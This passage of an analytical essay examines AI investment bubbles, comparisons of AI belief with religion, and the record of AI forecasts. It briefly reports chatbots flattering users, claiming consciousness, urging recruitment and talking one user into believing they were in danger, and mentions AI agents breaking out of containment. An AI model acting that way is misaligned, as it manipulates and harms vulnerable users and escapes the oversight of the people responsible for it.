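A technology can work and still disappoint its investors. Competition may pass the benefits to customers, as it did when rival railways served the same towns. Anthropic reported that price cuts and discounts had already cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Higher interest rates can also lower share prices by raising the return investors require. A simple formula values a share at next year's payment to shareholders divided by the difference between that required return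 and the rate at which the payments grow. Suppose the payment is $3 and grows by 5% a year. Investors who require 8% will pay $3 / 0.03 = $100. If they come to require 9%, they will pay $3 / 0.04 = $75, a quarter less, even though nothing about the company has changed.

Something like this may have happened in November 2026. In the week Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq fell by 10%, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) pointed out that long-term American government bonds were paying nearly 5% and that the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. Nvidia had also temporarily lost its chief executive over a personal scandal, which had nothing to do with how well AI works. *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* (Faridi, 2026) reported that by 1 December the S&P 500, a broader index, had lost its gains for the year and entered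 a correction, usually defined as a fall of 10% from a recent high. It is too early to say that a bubble has burst, since the Nasdaq fell almost eight times as far after 2000 as it did in the week Anthropic listed.

Croucher interpreted the fall in share prices as a judgement on how companies finance AI, and argued that the technology could thrive even if many of its backers failed. This seems right about existing AI, since a fall in share prices doesn't make it worse at mathematics or programming. It is less certain for future models, because developers need investors' money to train them, and the AI winters did slow research. Croucher noted that the European Central Bank had found that most of the giant American cloud companies were now spending more cash than they generated and borrowing the difference. If falling share prices make lenders lose confidence, they could delay the technology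 too.

Sceptics of the dot-com era also differed in what they doubted. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, but within a few years they were doing so. The economist Robert Shiller argued in March 2000 that shares were far too expensive, and prices began to fall almost at once. Citing "the sceptics of the dot-com era" in support of a view about AI is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which sceptics are meant.

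### Where the comparisons break down

None of the earlier technologies improved as fast, on a measure of ability, as LLMs have. On METR's measure, the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling roughly every 110 days, which is a tenfold increase in a year. A railway investor in 1845, by contrast, could plan on next year's locomotive being only slightly better than this year's. METR's figure happens to be close to WorldCom's for internet traffic, but WorldCom had a network to sell, while METR is an independent evaluator that publishes how it tests the models.

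Such rapid progress doesn't guarantee profit. Customers won't pay ten times as much for a model because it can complete tasks ten times as long, and a developer whose best model is out of date within months has little time to recover the cost of training it.

The assets also age differently. Trains still run on routes built by Victorian companies, and the fibre laid in the 1990s had barely deteriorated when demand arrived. AI chips lose much of their value within several years as better ones appear, so a company that bought too many could not simply wait for demand to grow. Buildings and power connections would last longer. Freely downloadable models and the mathematical results that AI has already produced would also last, and would remain available even if the original investors failed.

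By 2001, fibre companies had far more capacity than customers, and most of the fibre was unused. In 2026, Anthropic was paying a premium for computing power because it couldn't get enough. That shortage means customers are using what the AI boom has built so far. A glut could still follow, since companies order capacity years before it opens and all of them order more when it is scarce.

AI may also help to build its own successors. METR tentatively found that AI accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. This has no real counterpart in the other booms, since locomotives, for example, did not help engineers design better ones. If the effect continues, AI will grow faster than its past growth suggests. If a shortage of chips or money limits the effect, the older booms will become more relevant again.

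## Is strong belief in AI a form of religion?

Railway investors in the 1840s hoped for dividends. Some people expect far more from AI, including an end to disease, work and even death, while others expect it to end humanity. Believers and critics have both compared these hopes and fears with religion, but the comparison mixes four claims:

- **Borrowed language:** people talk about AI in religious words such as "god", "prophet" and "apocalypse".
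- **Descent:** ideas about AI grew historically out of religious ideas.
- **Function:** belief in AI does for people what religion does, such as giving them a purpose, a community or comfort about death.
- **Faith:** people believe in AI's future without evidence, or whatever the evidence.

Any of these can be true without the others. A driver who thanks "the algorithm gods" for a good shift uses religious language but probably doesn't worship anything. Many European universities grew out of church schools, but teaching chemistry there is not a religious activity. Football supporters get ritual and company from their club without thinking it divine, and an investor can buy shares on faith after a tip from a relative. A chant at a technology company is therefore evidence about its language, and perhaps its sense of community, but not about whether the staff had good reasons for what they were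 chanting.

### Content or function

According to Harrison's *The Pragmatics of Defining Religion in a Multi-cultural World*, most definitions of religion concern belief, feeling or function, and none is widely accepted. Whether strong belief in AI counts as a religion depends mostly on whether the definition concerns what people believe or what the belief does for them.

The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion by its content, as "belief in spiritual beings". According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, scholars often cite this as the first definition of its kind. Functional definitions instead count something as a religion if it unites a community or helps people face their deepest worries. The two approaches classify beliefs about AI differently.

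| Example | Belief in a spiritual being? | Purpose, comfort or community? |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast that AI will do most office work | No | Rarely |
| A hope of copying one's mind into a computer | No | Often |
| Devotion to an "awakened" chatbot | Arguably | Often |
| Support for a football club | No | Often |

Tylor's definition doesn't easily fit forms of Buddhism in which gods hardly matter, and a purely functional definition would count football clubs as religions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* describes a common modern usage in which "religion" refers to sets of social practices, with the world religions as the clearest examples. A private forecast about AI isn't a religion in this sense, however fervently someone believes it.

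### Noble and Geraci on descent

The best-known case that belief in technology descends from religion is the historian David Noble's 1997 book *The Religion of Technology*, which a 2011 blog post of the same name quotes at length. Noble argued that Western technology and Christianity had developed together, and he meant this "literally and historically". He said he was not making the looser claims that technology resembles religion or has become a new one with its own "clerical caste".

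Noble began his account in the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Erigena gave the mechanical arts a more honourable place than Augustine, who had regarded technology as a crutch for sinful people. Later thinkers hoped that technology could help restore the perfection humanity had lost. Noble traced this hope through Joachim of Fiore, a medieval abbot who expected knowledge to increase as the end of the world approached, to Francis Bacon, the space programme and AI.

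Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, objected in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* that the machines often came before the religious ideas. Medieval Europeans had better horse collars, more windmills and new ways of making glass before Joachim wrote. Barnes suspects that people wanted these things anyway and found religious reasons for them later, since inventors without such reasons might be suspected of worldliness or magic. This explanation is plausible for the Middle Ages but less so for Silicon Valley, where talk of building a god is more likely to embarrass a company than protect it.

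Barnes also complained that Noble never showed what proportion of engineers thought in religious terms. In *Techno-Eschatology*, Gerrie (2005) made a similar point about Noble's choice of thinkers, who were mostly intellectuals in favour of progress. Noble says little about religious critics of technology, or about groups such as the Mennonites. He also asked whether society could safely continue a "system of blind belief", a question that goes beyond history. Gerrie replied that the people in the book weren't blind believers, because they had argued openly for their views. Noble's evidence shows that some influential people connected technology with salvation, but not that most engineers did, or that today's engineers do so without knowing it.

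In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) makes a narrower case. He lists three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in this world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular science books, mainly those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

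In these books, the human body alienates people because it learns slowly, forgets and dies. Computers improve exponentially until they far surpass human intelligence, in an event called the Singularity. People then copy, or "upload", their minds into machines and live for ever in a virtual world, where they can also bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Nearly all of the writers reject God, but they give God's role of guaranteeing the outcome to technological progress, which they consider inevitable. Kurzweil has called this work a "spiritual quest".

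In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) supports the argument with a comparison to Japan. If religion shapes what people hope for from machines, people in a country with different religions should hope for different things. Shinto priests performed rituals when Japanese factories introduced industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots had the potential for buddhahood. Japanese writers on robots generally did not promise an escape from the body. The contrast is suggestive, but the two cultures differ in many ways, and Japan's government and industry also worked hard to give the country its reputation for loving robots.

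The parallel with religion is close for Moravec and Kurzweil but much weaker for most of the claims people now make about language models. Matt Shumer's viral essay, for example, was mostly about office jobs. Fears of extinction may also draw on the Cold War, a more recent source than the Book of Revelation. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, ThePrint's extract from Geraci's later book, mentions Cold War anxieties, and the 2023 statement on AI risk compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

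### Singler on jokes and gods

For *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) collected every tweet she could find that used this phrase between September 2014 and October 2019, 181 in total. Most were about good luck online, such as a video that suddenly found an audience or a run of good song recommendations. The biggest surge came in March 2018, after a Twitter executive repeated the phrase, which he had heard from a driver for the taxi service Lyft after the app gave the driver a good day's work.

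Singler found a religious element beyond the phrase itself, such as an altar or a prayer, in only 26 of the tweets (14%). She argues that even jokes matter, because a new movement can use an online conversation as its tradition. She had earlier studied Jediism, which grew out of the *Star Wars* films. She does not claim that the tweets changed anyone's beliefs, and says that showing an effect on how people talk would require a much larger offline study.

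Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, reads Singler's article as an argument against disenchantment, the theory that science and technology drain the world of magic. A couple of hundred tweets are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, but they do show that people who deal with opaque software every day still find religious words useful, especially when the software affects their income.

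Critics also use religious language. The blog post *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* contrasts two of them. The writer Ian Bogost compares faith in algorithms to religion as a rhetorical device, while the computer scientist Jaron Lanier was responding to technologists' own talk of transcendence. Anyone who counts religious language about AI needs to separate critics' metaphors from what technologists say themselves, or the metaphors will be mistaken for evidence against the people being criticised.

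Some people treat AI as an object of belief. Giulio Prisco, a founder of the Turing Church, hopes that people will one day "build Gods" and resurrect the dead with advanced technology, and says one of his aims is to "hack religion". Other futurists reject the comparison. Mitchell Howe, writing about an imagined AI that would run the world much as a systems operator runs a network, pointed out that it would not expect worship, had not created the universe, would take orders from mortals and might never exist. This is a good answer to someone who defines religion by its content, but it doesn't rule out the claim that belief in AI functions as a religion, because people can find a purpose in bringing about a future without worshipping anything in it.

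In *Will AI Create a Religion?*, Singler (2023) examined how people online answer that question and found parallels between their answers and scholars' theories of religion. She is wary of the popular idea that AI fills a gap left by God. This idea assumes that technology has driven religion out, which many sociologists dispute. It also assumes that people turn to religion only out of need, when culture, beauty and desire draw them to it too.

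### Chants and an effigy at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, led the most famous rituals. The newsletter writer Gravestein quotes a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, whose reporters spoke to ten current and former employees. Three who had worked with Sutskever said he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. He kept telling people to "feel the AGI", and at the company's 2022 holiday party he led employees in chanting it. At a leadership retreat the next year, he burned a wooden effigy of an AI that fails to do what people want, according to two people familiar with the event. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023) took the story from *The Atlantic*, so it isn't an independent source.

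Sutskever also told his team in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, and that going into it would be optional. Fortune (2025) reported this from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed some 90 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI had only a few hundred employees at the time of the party, and nobody knows how many of them meant what they chanted. The chant probably created a feeling of unity, as religious rituals often do, but people also chant at sales conferences. The effigy stood for a danger, so burning it was closer to Bonfire Night than to worship.

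These stories are weak evidence that the staff believed in AGI on faith. By the 2022 party OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, which the public did not see until March 2023, so employees had evidence that outsiders lacked. Sutskever's reason for the bunker was a forecast, though it may be wrong or overdramatic. He thought governments would want such a powerful technology badly enough to put its makers in danger.

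### A church with hardly any congregation

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, registered a church called Way of the Future, whose mission was to develop and worship a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence". The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* suggests the church may have been the most formal attempt to organise a community around belief in AI.

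Valentino (2024) found in *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* that the tax records of Levandowski's church showed no activities, assets, income or spending from its opening in 2015 until 2017. It had no building or liturgy. Levandowski drafted its bylaws in May 2017, a day after his new employer, Uber, threatened to fire him for refusing to cooperate in a lawsuit over files he had taken from Google. He then presented the church to the press. It closed in 2021 and gave its $175,172 to a civil rights fund.

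In November 2023 Levandowski announced that he was reviving the church and that "a couple thousand people" had joined. A year later, apart from articles and legal filings, the only trace of it Valentino could find online was a Reddit group with 342 members, including Valentino. It isn't clear whether Levandowski is involved with the group. When Valentino asked the moderator for an interview, the moderator replied that "it tells me not to speak to the press".

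Way of the Future called itself a religion and had a future god, so it resembles a religion fairly closely in language and content. For years it had no visible members, so it did almost nothing that a religion does for its followers. The anthropologist Webb Keane told Valentino that only Levandowski could say whether he was sincere. The church's heavy press coverage makes it easy to overestimate how many people want to worship AI.

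Established religions have also experimented with AI. In June 2023, hundreds of people attended a Lutheran service in Germany that ChatGPT led through an avatar on a screen. They came to worship God or out of curiosity, so the event isn't evidence that AI is becoming a religion.

### "Awakened" chatbots

In 2025 a looser kind of group appeared, whose members believe that their chatbots have woken up. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, software engineer Adele Lopez described chatbots taking on a persona that claims to be conscious and encourages the user to wake others. Gizmodo reported that users of different companies' chatbots kept using the same words, including "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice". Their favourite symbol was the spiral, so Lopez called the phenomenon spiralism. Members meet on Reddit and Discord, where some try to spread the message, according to The Week's *Spiralism is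 the new cult AI users are falling into*.

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) explains the process with ideas from the study of religion. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann uses "kindling" to describe how an invisible being comes to feel real through practice. People in charismatic churches at first experience God's voice as their own, and come to hear it as external only after months of prayer. Worshippers have to imagine both sides of the conversation, whereas a chatbot supplies the other side immediately, and its user may have no pastor or friend nearby to notice if things go wrong.

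Several members date their awakening to April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had also just let ChatGPT remember earlier chats. This timing suggests that the product's design contributed greatly to these awakenings, though nobody has yet measured whether cases rose that month.

The shared imagery is weak evidence that members have found something real, though they could easily take it as confirmation. The models learned from similar texts, and some drift towards spiritual themes even in conversations with only other models. Interviewed by Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Singler said that generative AI reassembles old material, so a new AI god can look original to someone who doesn't know the older ones.

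Nobody knows how many people belong to these groups, and the closest figures measure other things. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which long conversations with a chatbot left people confident of outlandish beliefs. Not all of those beliefs were religious, and Lopez thought psychosis was the exception among spiral users. Pollak and colleagues cite polls in which about 10% of adults said AI was already conscious, but most of those adults presumably don't worship it.

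The best case for calling a belief in AI religious is a group whose members believe in something like a spiritual being, share symbols and rituals, and find meaning in them. Some also seem to hold the belief on faith. In one conversation described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a user offered articles and friends' accounts as evidence against the chatbot's sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that discovering a secret had put them in danger. Another user called a chatbot "sacred" and "divine".

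Ordinary compassion could explain some of the devotion, however. A reader replying to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that users who post on a chatbot's behalf may think they are giving humanitarian aid to a being in trouble. They might be wrong about the chatbot, but trying to help it would be no more a form of worship than campaigning for farm animals.

### GPTheology on Reddit

In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) use "GPTheology" to mean treating AI as divine. They searched six Reddit forums, including r/singularity and r/Christianity, for phrases such as "worship AI", "AI cult" and "upload my mind", and collected 2,051 posts and comments. A small language model extracted 7,857 religious or spiritual points from these, and software grouped them into 29 themes.

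The texts included hopes of digital immortality, warnings about the Antichrist, and accounts of simulated conversations with dead relatives, which some people called a blessing. One user claimed to be "ready to serve the AI Goddess, even if it means death". Another was polite to chatbots so that "when the AI revolution comes, it will spare me". Cheres and colleagues acknowledge that many of these remarks were half joking.

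The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers picked texts by searching for certain phrases, then had a model look for religious meaning in them. A search for "AI god" will find people writing about an AI god whatever most users think, which weakens the researchers' argument that users' own religious language shows the theme was not imposed from outside. Some of the search phrases, such as "I ask AI for life advice" and "daily prompts", weren't religious. At most 2,051 people wrote the texts, and an unknown number of them were joking, criticising the idea or defending Christianity against it.

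Cheres and colleagues also match AI terms with religious ones, so that a prompt corresponds to a prayer, a model nobody fully understands to a mystery of faith, and an expert's warning to a prophecy. The scheme is too flexible, since a search engine query could also be a prayer and a flood warning a prophecy. People may consult ChatGPT about religion for practical reasons. According to *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), early studies suggest that people bring it theological and moral questions partly because it is always available and religious authorities may be distant or contested. People can also use a library for this part of a priest's job, so using ChatGPT for it need not be religious.

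### What religious people think of AI

If AI were a substitute for religion, one might expect devout people to be less keen on AI. Two surveys in *God or the Machine?* (2026) fit this expectation. More religious people tended to be more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and to see it as more of a threat in a sample of 411 religious Americans. The American survey also tested possible reasons, including the belief that God created people in his image and a dislike of "playing God".

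The surveys can't show that religion causes the dislike. The American one left out people with no religion, so it compares the more devout with the less devout. Both countries are mainly Christian, and Singler warned Brickell against treating even one religion as if all its members agreed. Disliking AI also doesn't show that people see it as a rival faith, since many religious people oppose human cloning without thinking of cloning as a religion.

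These questions measured how people feel about AI, not how powerful they expect it to become. A devout person may fear AI because they agree with enthusiasts that it will change everything, but think the change will be bad.

Gravestein quotes other research finding that people whose jobs exposed them more to AI became less religious over time. This fits the idea that AI takes over some of religion's practical uses. But someone who stops going to church has not necessarily started believing in AI.

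### From resemblance to falsehood

People who call belief in AI a religion often mean that it is unreasonable. Their argument, when spelled out, goes something like this:

1. The belief that AI will transform the world resembles a religious belief.
2. People hold beliefs like that on faith.
3. Beliefs that people hold on faith are probably false.
4. So AI probably won't transform the world.

The resemblance is partly real, but any story of radical change will share some features with religious ones. In 1967 the World Health Organization intensified its campaign to eradicate smallpox, aiming to finish within ten years. It had an ancient evil, a promised deliverance, devoted workers and a deadline, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Geraci could fairly reply that his parallels are more specific, because the smallpox campaign did not offer anyone a new body or the return of the dead.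 That reply supports comparing religion with belief in mind uploading, but gives little support for comparing it with the belief that AI agents will write most software.

Gravestein goes beyond noting a resemblance to religion and calls the expectation of AGI within a decade or two "entirely faith-based", because nobody knows whether such a system is possible. This confuses an uncertain belief with a groundless one. A doctor's prognosis is uncertain but can rest on good evidence. A better test of faith is whether believers say what would prove them wrong, and many do. Shumer, for example, set a one-year deadline for his forecast about AI working independently. Other beliefs about AI are much harder to test, such as the belief that a copied mind would still be the same person.

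A belief with religious origins can still be true. The astronomer Johannes Kepler, whom Noble quotes on humanity as the image of God, looked for a divine harmony in the heavens and found the correct laws of planetary motion. Astronomers accept these laws because they fit the observations, regardless of Kepler's motives.

A stronger argument is that past prophecies have a poor record. Geraci wrote in *Engineering Prophecies* that "Prophetic books don't have much track record at producing apocalyptic outcomes," and added that champions of godlike machines rarely explain how AI would get from answering emails to being godlike. This is a sensible reason to start out doubtful, though later evidence could outweigh it.

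Suppose someone gives AI a 2% chance of matching people at most intellectual work within a decade, then sees results that are 50 times as likely if this will happen as if it won't. The odds rise from 2:98 to 100:98, a chance of about 51%. The figure of 50 is invented, but proofs of famous theorems and agents that work for a day or more are clearly some evidence for the forecast. They aren't much evidence that people will live for ever as software, so someone who also gave that a 2% chance should barely change that estimate.

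The religious label also fits sceptics about as well as it fits enthusiasts. Some sceptics hold to a creed ("stochastic parrot", which Freddie deBoer defended regardless of what LLMs can do), cite authorities without checking them, and expect a day of judgement when the bubble will burst. Calling deBoer's view a religion would still be silly, and calling belief in AI a religion is no better an argument.

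### The scholars' replies

Most of these objections don't weaken Geraci's main argument. He wrote in 2010 that the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil mattered "whether or not they are plausible", because popular books influence how people discuss robots and why they fund them. He wanted the public to notice the religious aims and debate them openly, which is a reasonable request even if the forecasts are correct.

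Geraci and Robinson go further and say that people who advocate a future of immortal minds in machines "have engaged in religious work". They define religion here by its content, the promise of transcendence. The description seems fair for someone who expects to live for ever inside a computer, but it would be odd for an ordinary medical researcher who wants to slow ageing. Yet both want people to live longer, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line.

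Singler replies that "religion" should not be a dirty word. People who laugh at the comparison, she told Brickell, miss how collective and ritualised their own talk about AI is, and they ignore thousands of years of thinking about the same questions. She is probably right about both. But most people who hear a forecast called "a religion" will take it as an accusation, so a scholar who means the word neutrally has the same difficulty as one who uses "hype" neutrally.

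Singler is less convincing about danger. Randall Reed, another scholar of religion, has argued that a superintelligent AI might acquire godlike power and so become a real threat. Singler answered in 2020 that this overlooks how far such scenarios are themselves products of apocalyptic cultures. They may well be, but scenarios that people first imagined in an apocalyptic mood can still come true, as one did when AI agents broke out of containment in 2026.

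The comparison is most useful where evidence about AI's abilities explains little. If an agent fixes bugs, that is enough to explain why a programmer uses it. Without a theory of religion, it is harder to explain why some people want to become software, why users who have never met describe their chatbots' awakening in the same words, or why a chief scientist would burn a statue at a management retreat. Studies of religious groups also offer a way to think about what believers do when a predicted date passes and nothing happens, which is the subject of the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*.

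## What happens to belief when predictions fail or come true?

Many people think that a failed prophecy makes committed believers more fervent. The idea comes mostly from *When Prophecy Fails*, in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area. Martin believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages saying that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came.

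The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. The date passed without saucers or a flood. In the psychologists' account, Martin then received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. Members who had turned most reporters away now contacted the press.

Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. When a prophecy fails, someone who lost a job over it can admit the mistake, which is painful, or look for new support for the belief, for example by winning converts. The original claim was narrower than the popular version and applied only if people sincerely held a belief and acted on it, had made sacrifices they couldn't easily undo, saw a specific prediction clearly fail, and had other believers around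 them.

### What the researchers left out

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time to argue that the main claims of the 1956 book are false. Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Its members sent the prophecy to editors, planned a book of Martin's teachings, and pressed some visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

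The psychologists classified two similar visits differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists counted this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, which they presented as energetic recruiting.

The researchers also interfered with the group. Martin's followers believed Riecken was a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, went outside, and asked Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up too much to doubt. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. This visibly cheered Martin up, and she wrote the message about the cancelled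 flood. Another observer invented a prophetic dream and faked messages from aliens. Researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

The group soon broke up. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings mentions the prediction. Researchers mostly found that failed predictions harmed other groups too. A Baha'i group shrank, for example, and Jehovah's Witnesses made less effort to win converts after their predictions failed. Kelly adds that reviews of such cases suffer from survivorship bias, because scholars can easily visit sects that outlived their prophecies but can't visit those that vanished.

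Kelly is convincing about the interference and the collapse. He is less convincing when he says the psychologists knew their conclusions were false, since people can meddle with a study and still believe its results. Martin's followers also defended the prophecy for a few days. Laughead later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts this as backing down, but it sounds just as much like a reinterpretation.

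The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. Kelly answers that their failed prediction was not about whether UFOs exist. This seems right, since an investor who loses money on one railway can still reasonably think railways have a future.

### Cognitive dissonance without the flying saucers

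The theory doesn't depend on Martin's group. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), which the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote, defends it by pointing to thousands of later experiments. In a 1975 experiment, Christians who believed an article saying that Jesus was not the son of God then reported stronger belief in his divinity.

The largest single test gave a mixed result. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had people write an essay in favour of something they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. According to dissonance theory, people who feel free to refuse should change their minds more, because those under orders can blame the orders. The 39 laboratories recruited 4,898 participants, according to *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024). Writers moved towards the view they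 had defended, but those who had been offered a choice moved no further than the rest.

Harmon-Jones and her co-author object that even the group with little choice felt fairly free. They also ask why anyone would replicate a 1983 article in which only one of two studies had worked, though this criticism applies as much to the original evidence as to the replication.

People probably defend beliefs they have sacrificed a lot for. That doesn't mean a failed prediction usually makes a movement grow, and Martin's group is no longer good evidence that it does. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, enthusiasm for AI fell. It revived six months later, partly because of Shumer's essay and partly because there were agents that worked.

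### How promoters repair a promise

Unlike a prophecy that a flood will come on a certain date, most technological promises leave room to argue about whether they were kept. In 2000 Frank Geels and Wim Smit looked back at failed forecasts about transport and argued that promoters set early promises high partly to win money and attention. If so, the results are almost bound to fall short. Sociologists of expectations have found that promoters who want to keep their backers then revise the date, change the definition or move to a new promise.

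In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. By early 2026, he had moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. One delay means little, but repeated delays are evidence against the forecaster. Suppose someone says every January that there is an 80% chance of success by December. If that figure were right each time, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. After three failures, the forecaster would look badly overconfident, even if success came in the fourth year.

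OpenAI has defined AGI differently in different contexts. Its 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A later agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and in August 2025 Altman said it was "not a super useful term". He had a point, given how much the definitions vary, but a company that drops the term also can't be judged on whether it achieved AGI.

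Altman has also moved on to a new promise. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. This made AGI sound almost finished, though nobody had built it yet.

Audiences often tolerate missed predictions. Investors who have already paid have little to gain from declaring a failure, and users tend to compare a product with last year's version rather than with what was promised. Sometimes a late result is also nearly as good as one that arrives on time. OpenAI reached a billion weekly users seven months after its own deadline, and hardly anyone held the delay against it.

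Sceptics also adjust their arguments when their predictions fail. Aaronson complains of a "shell game" in which people say that nobody ever denied AI could do whatever it has just done, then name a new feat that would change their minds. He doesn't name anyone, so it's hard to say how common this is. deBoer, though, set a standard that almost no improvement could meet. He wrote that the problem with hallucination, when a chatbot invents facts, is "not the rate at which it happens but that it happens at all". He had in mind tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, but people make mistakes in those tasks too, and hospitals and banks care a great deal about the rate.

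### Eight forecasts

Few famous forecasts about AI include both a clear claim and a date. The economist Bryan Caplan made one in January 2023, just after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his exams. He bet that no AI would be able to get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029.

The table lists Caplan's bet with seven other forecasts. All eight were made by a prominent person or firm after ChatGPT launched, and outsiders could check each one by December 2026. In four of them, the forecaster expected more from AI than most people did at the time, and in the other four, less. Gary Marcus appears twice because he puts dates on his predictions more often than most sceptics do.

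| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **More than most expected** | | |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for software as a whole, though Amodei said it came true in parts of Anthropic |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights, probably in 2026 | Right, most clearly in mathematics |
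| Shumer, February 2026 | AI able to work independently for days within a year | Right by METR's measure, at a 50% success rate |
| **Less than most expected** | | |
| Caplan, January 2023 | No AI getting As on five of six exams by January 2029 | Almost certainly wrong; GPT-4 got an A on one in March 2023 |
| Gartner, July 2024 | Companies dropping at least 30% of generative AI projects after a proof of concept by the end of 2025 | Probably right; firms in S&P Global's 2025 survey scrapped 46% on average |
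| Marcus, August 2024 | A collapse of the generative AI bubble, probably by the end of 2024 | Wrong |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right on most definitions |

The even score is meaningless, because anyone who picks famous forecasts already knows how they turned out, and a different eight could easily favour either side. The kinds of error are more informative. Musk and Amodei expected AI to match people, or to spread through a whole profession, far too soon. Caplan underestimated how fast models would improve at a well-defined test, and Marcus underestimated how long investors would keep funding AI. Gartner forecast what companies would do with AI, and pessimistic forecasts about that were easier to get right.

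### What forecasters said in 2022

People who wrote down probabilities in advance provide a better record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some experts in fields such as AI and climate, others "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They gave forecasts on 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

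| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four outcomes are treated as independent, together they are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That ratio greatly overstates how much more one should trust the experts, because the same improvement in models raised all four results. For the olympiad alone, the ratio is just under four.

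Across all the answered questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. It looks as though experts in both fields expected faster progress than outsiders did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

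Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. deBoer had called the bet that tomorrow will be more or less like today "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". The tournament results partly support him, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that hardly moved. But LLMs were changing quickly, so assuming no change was a poor way to forecast them.

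Accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term dangers, so the results are little help in judging who is right about human extinction. The next batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Two measures that moved quickly

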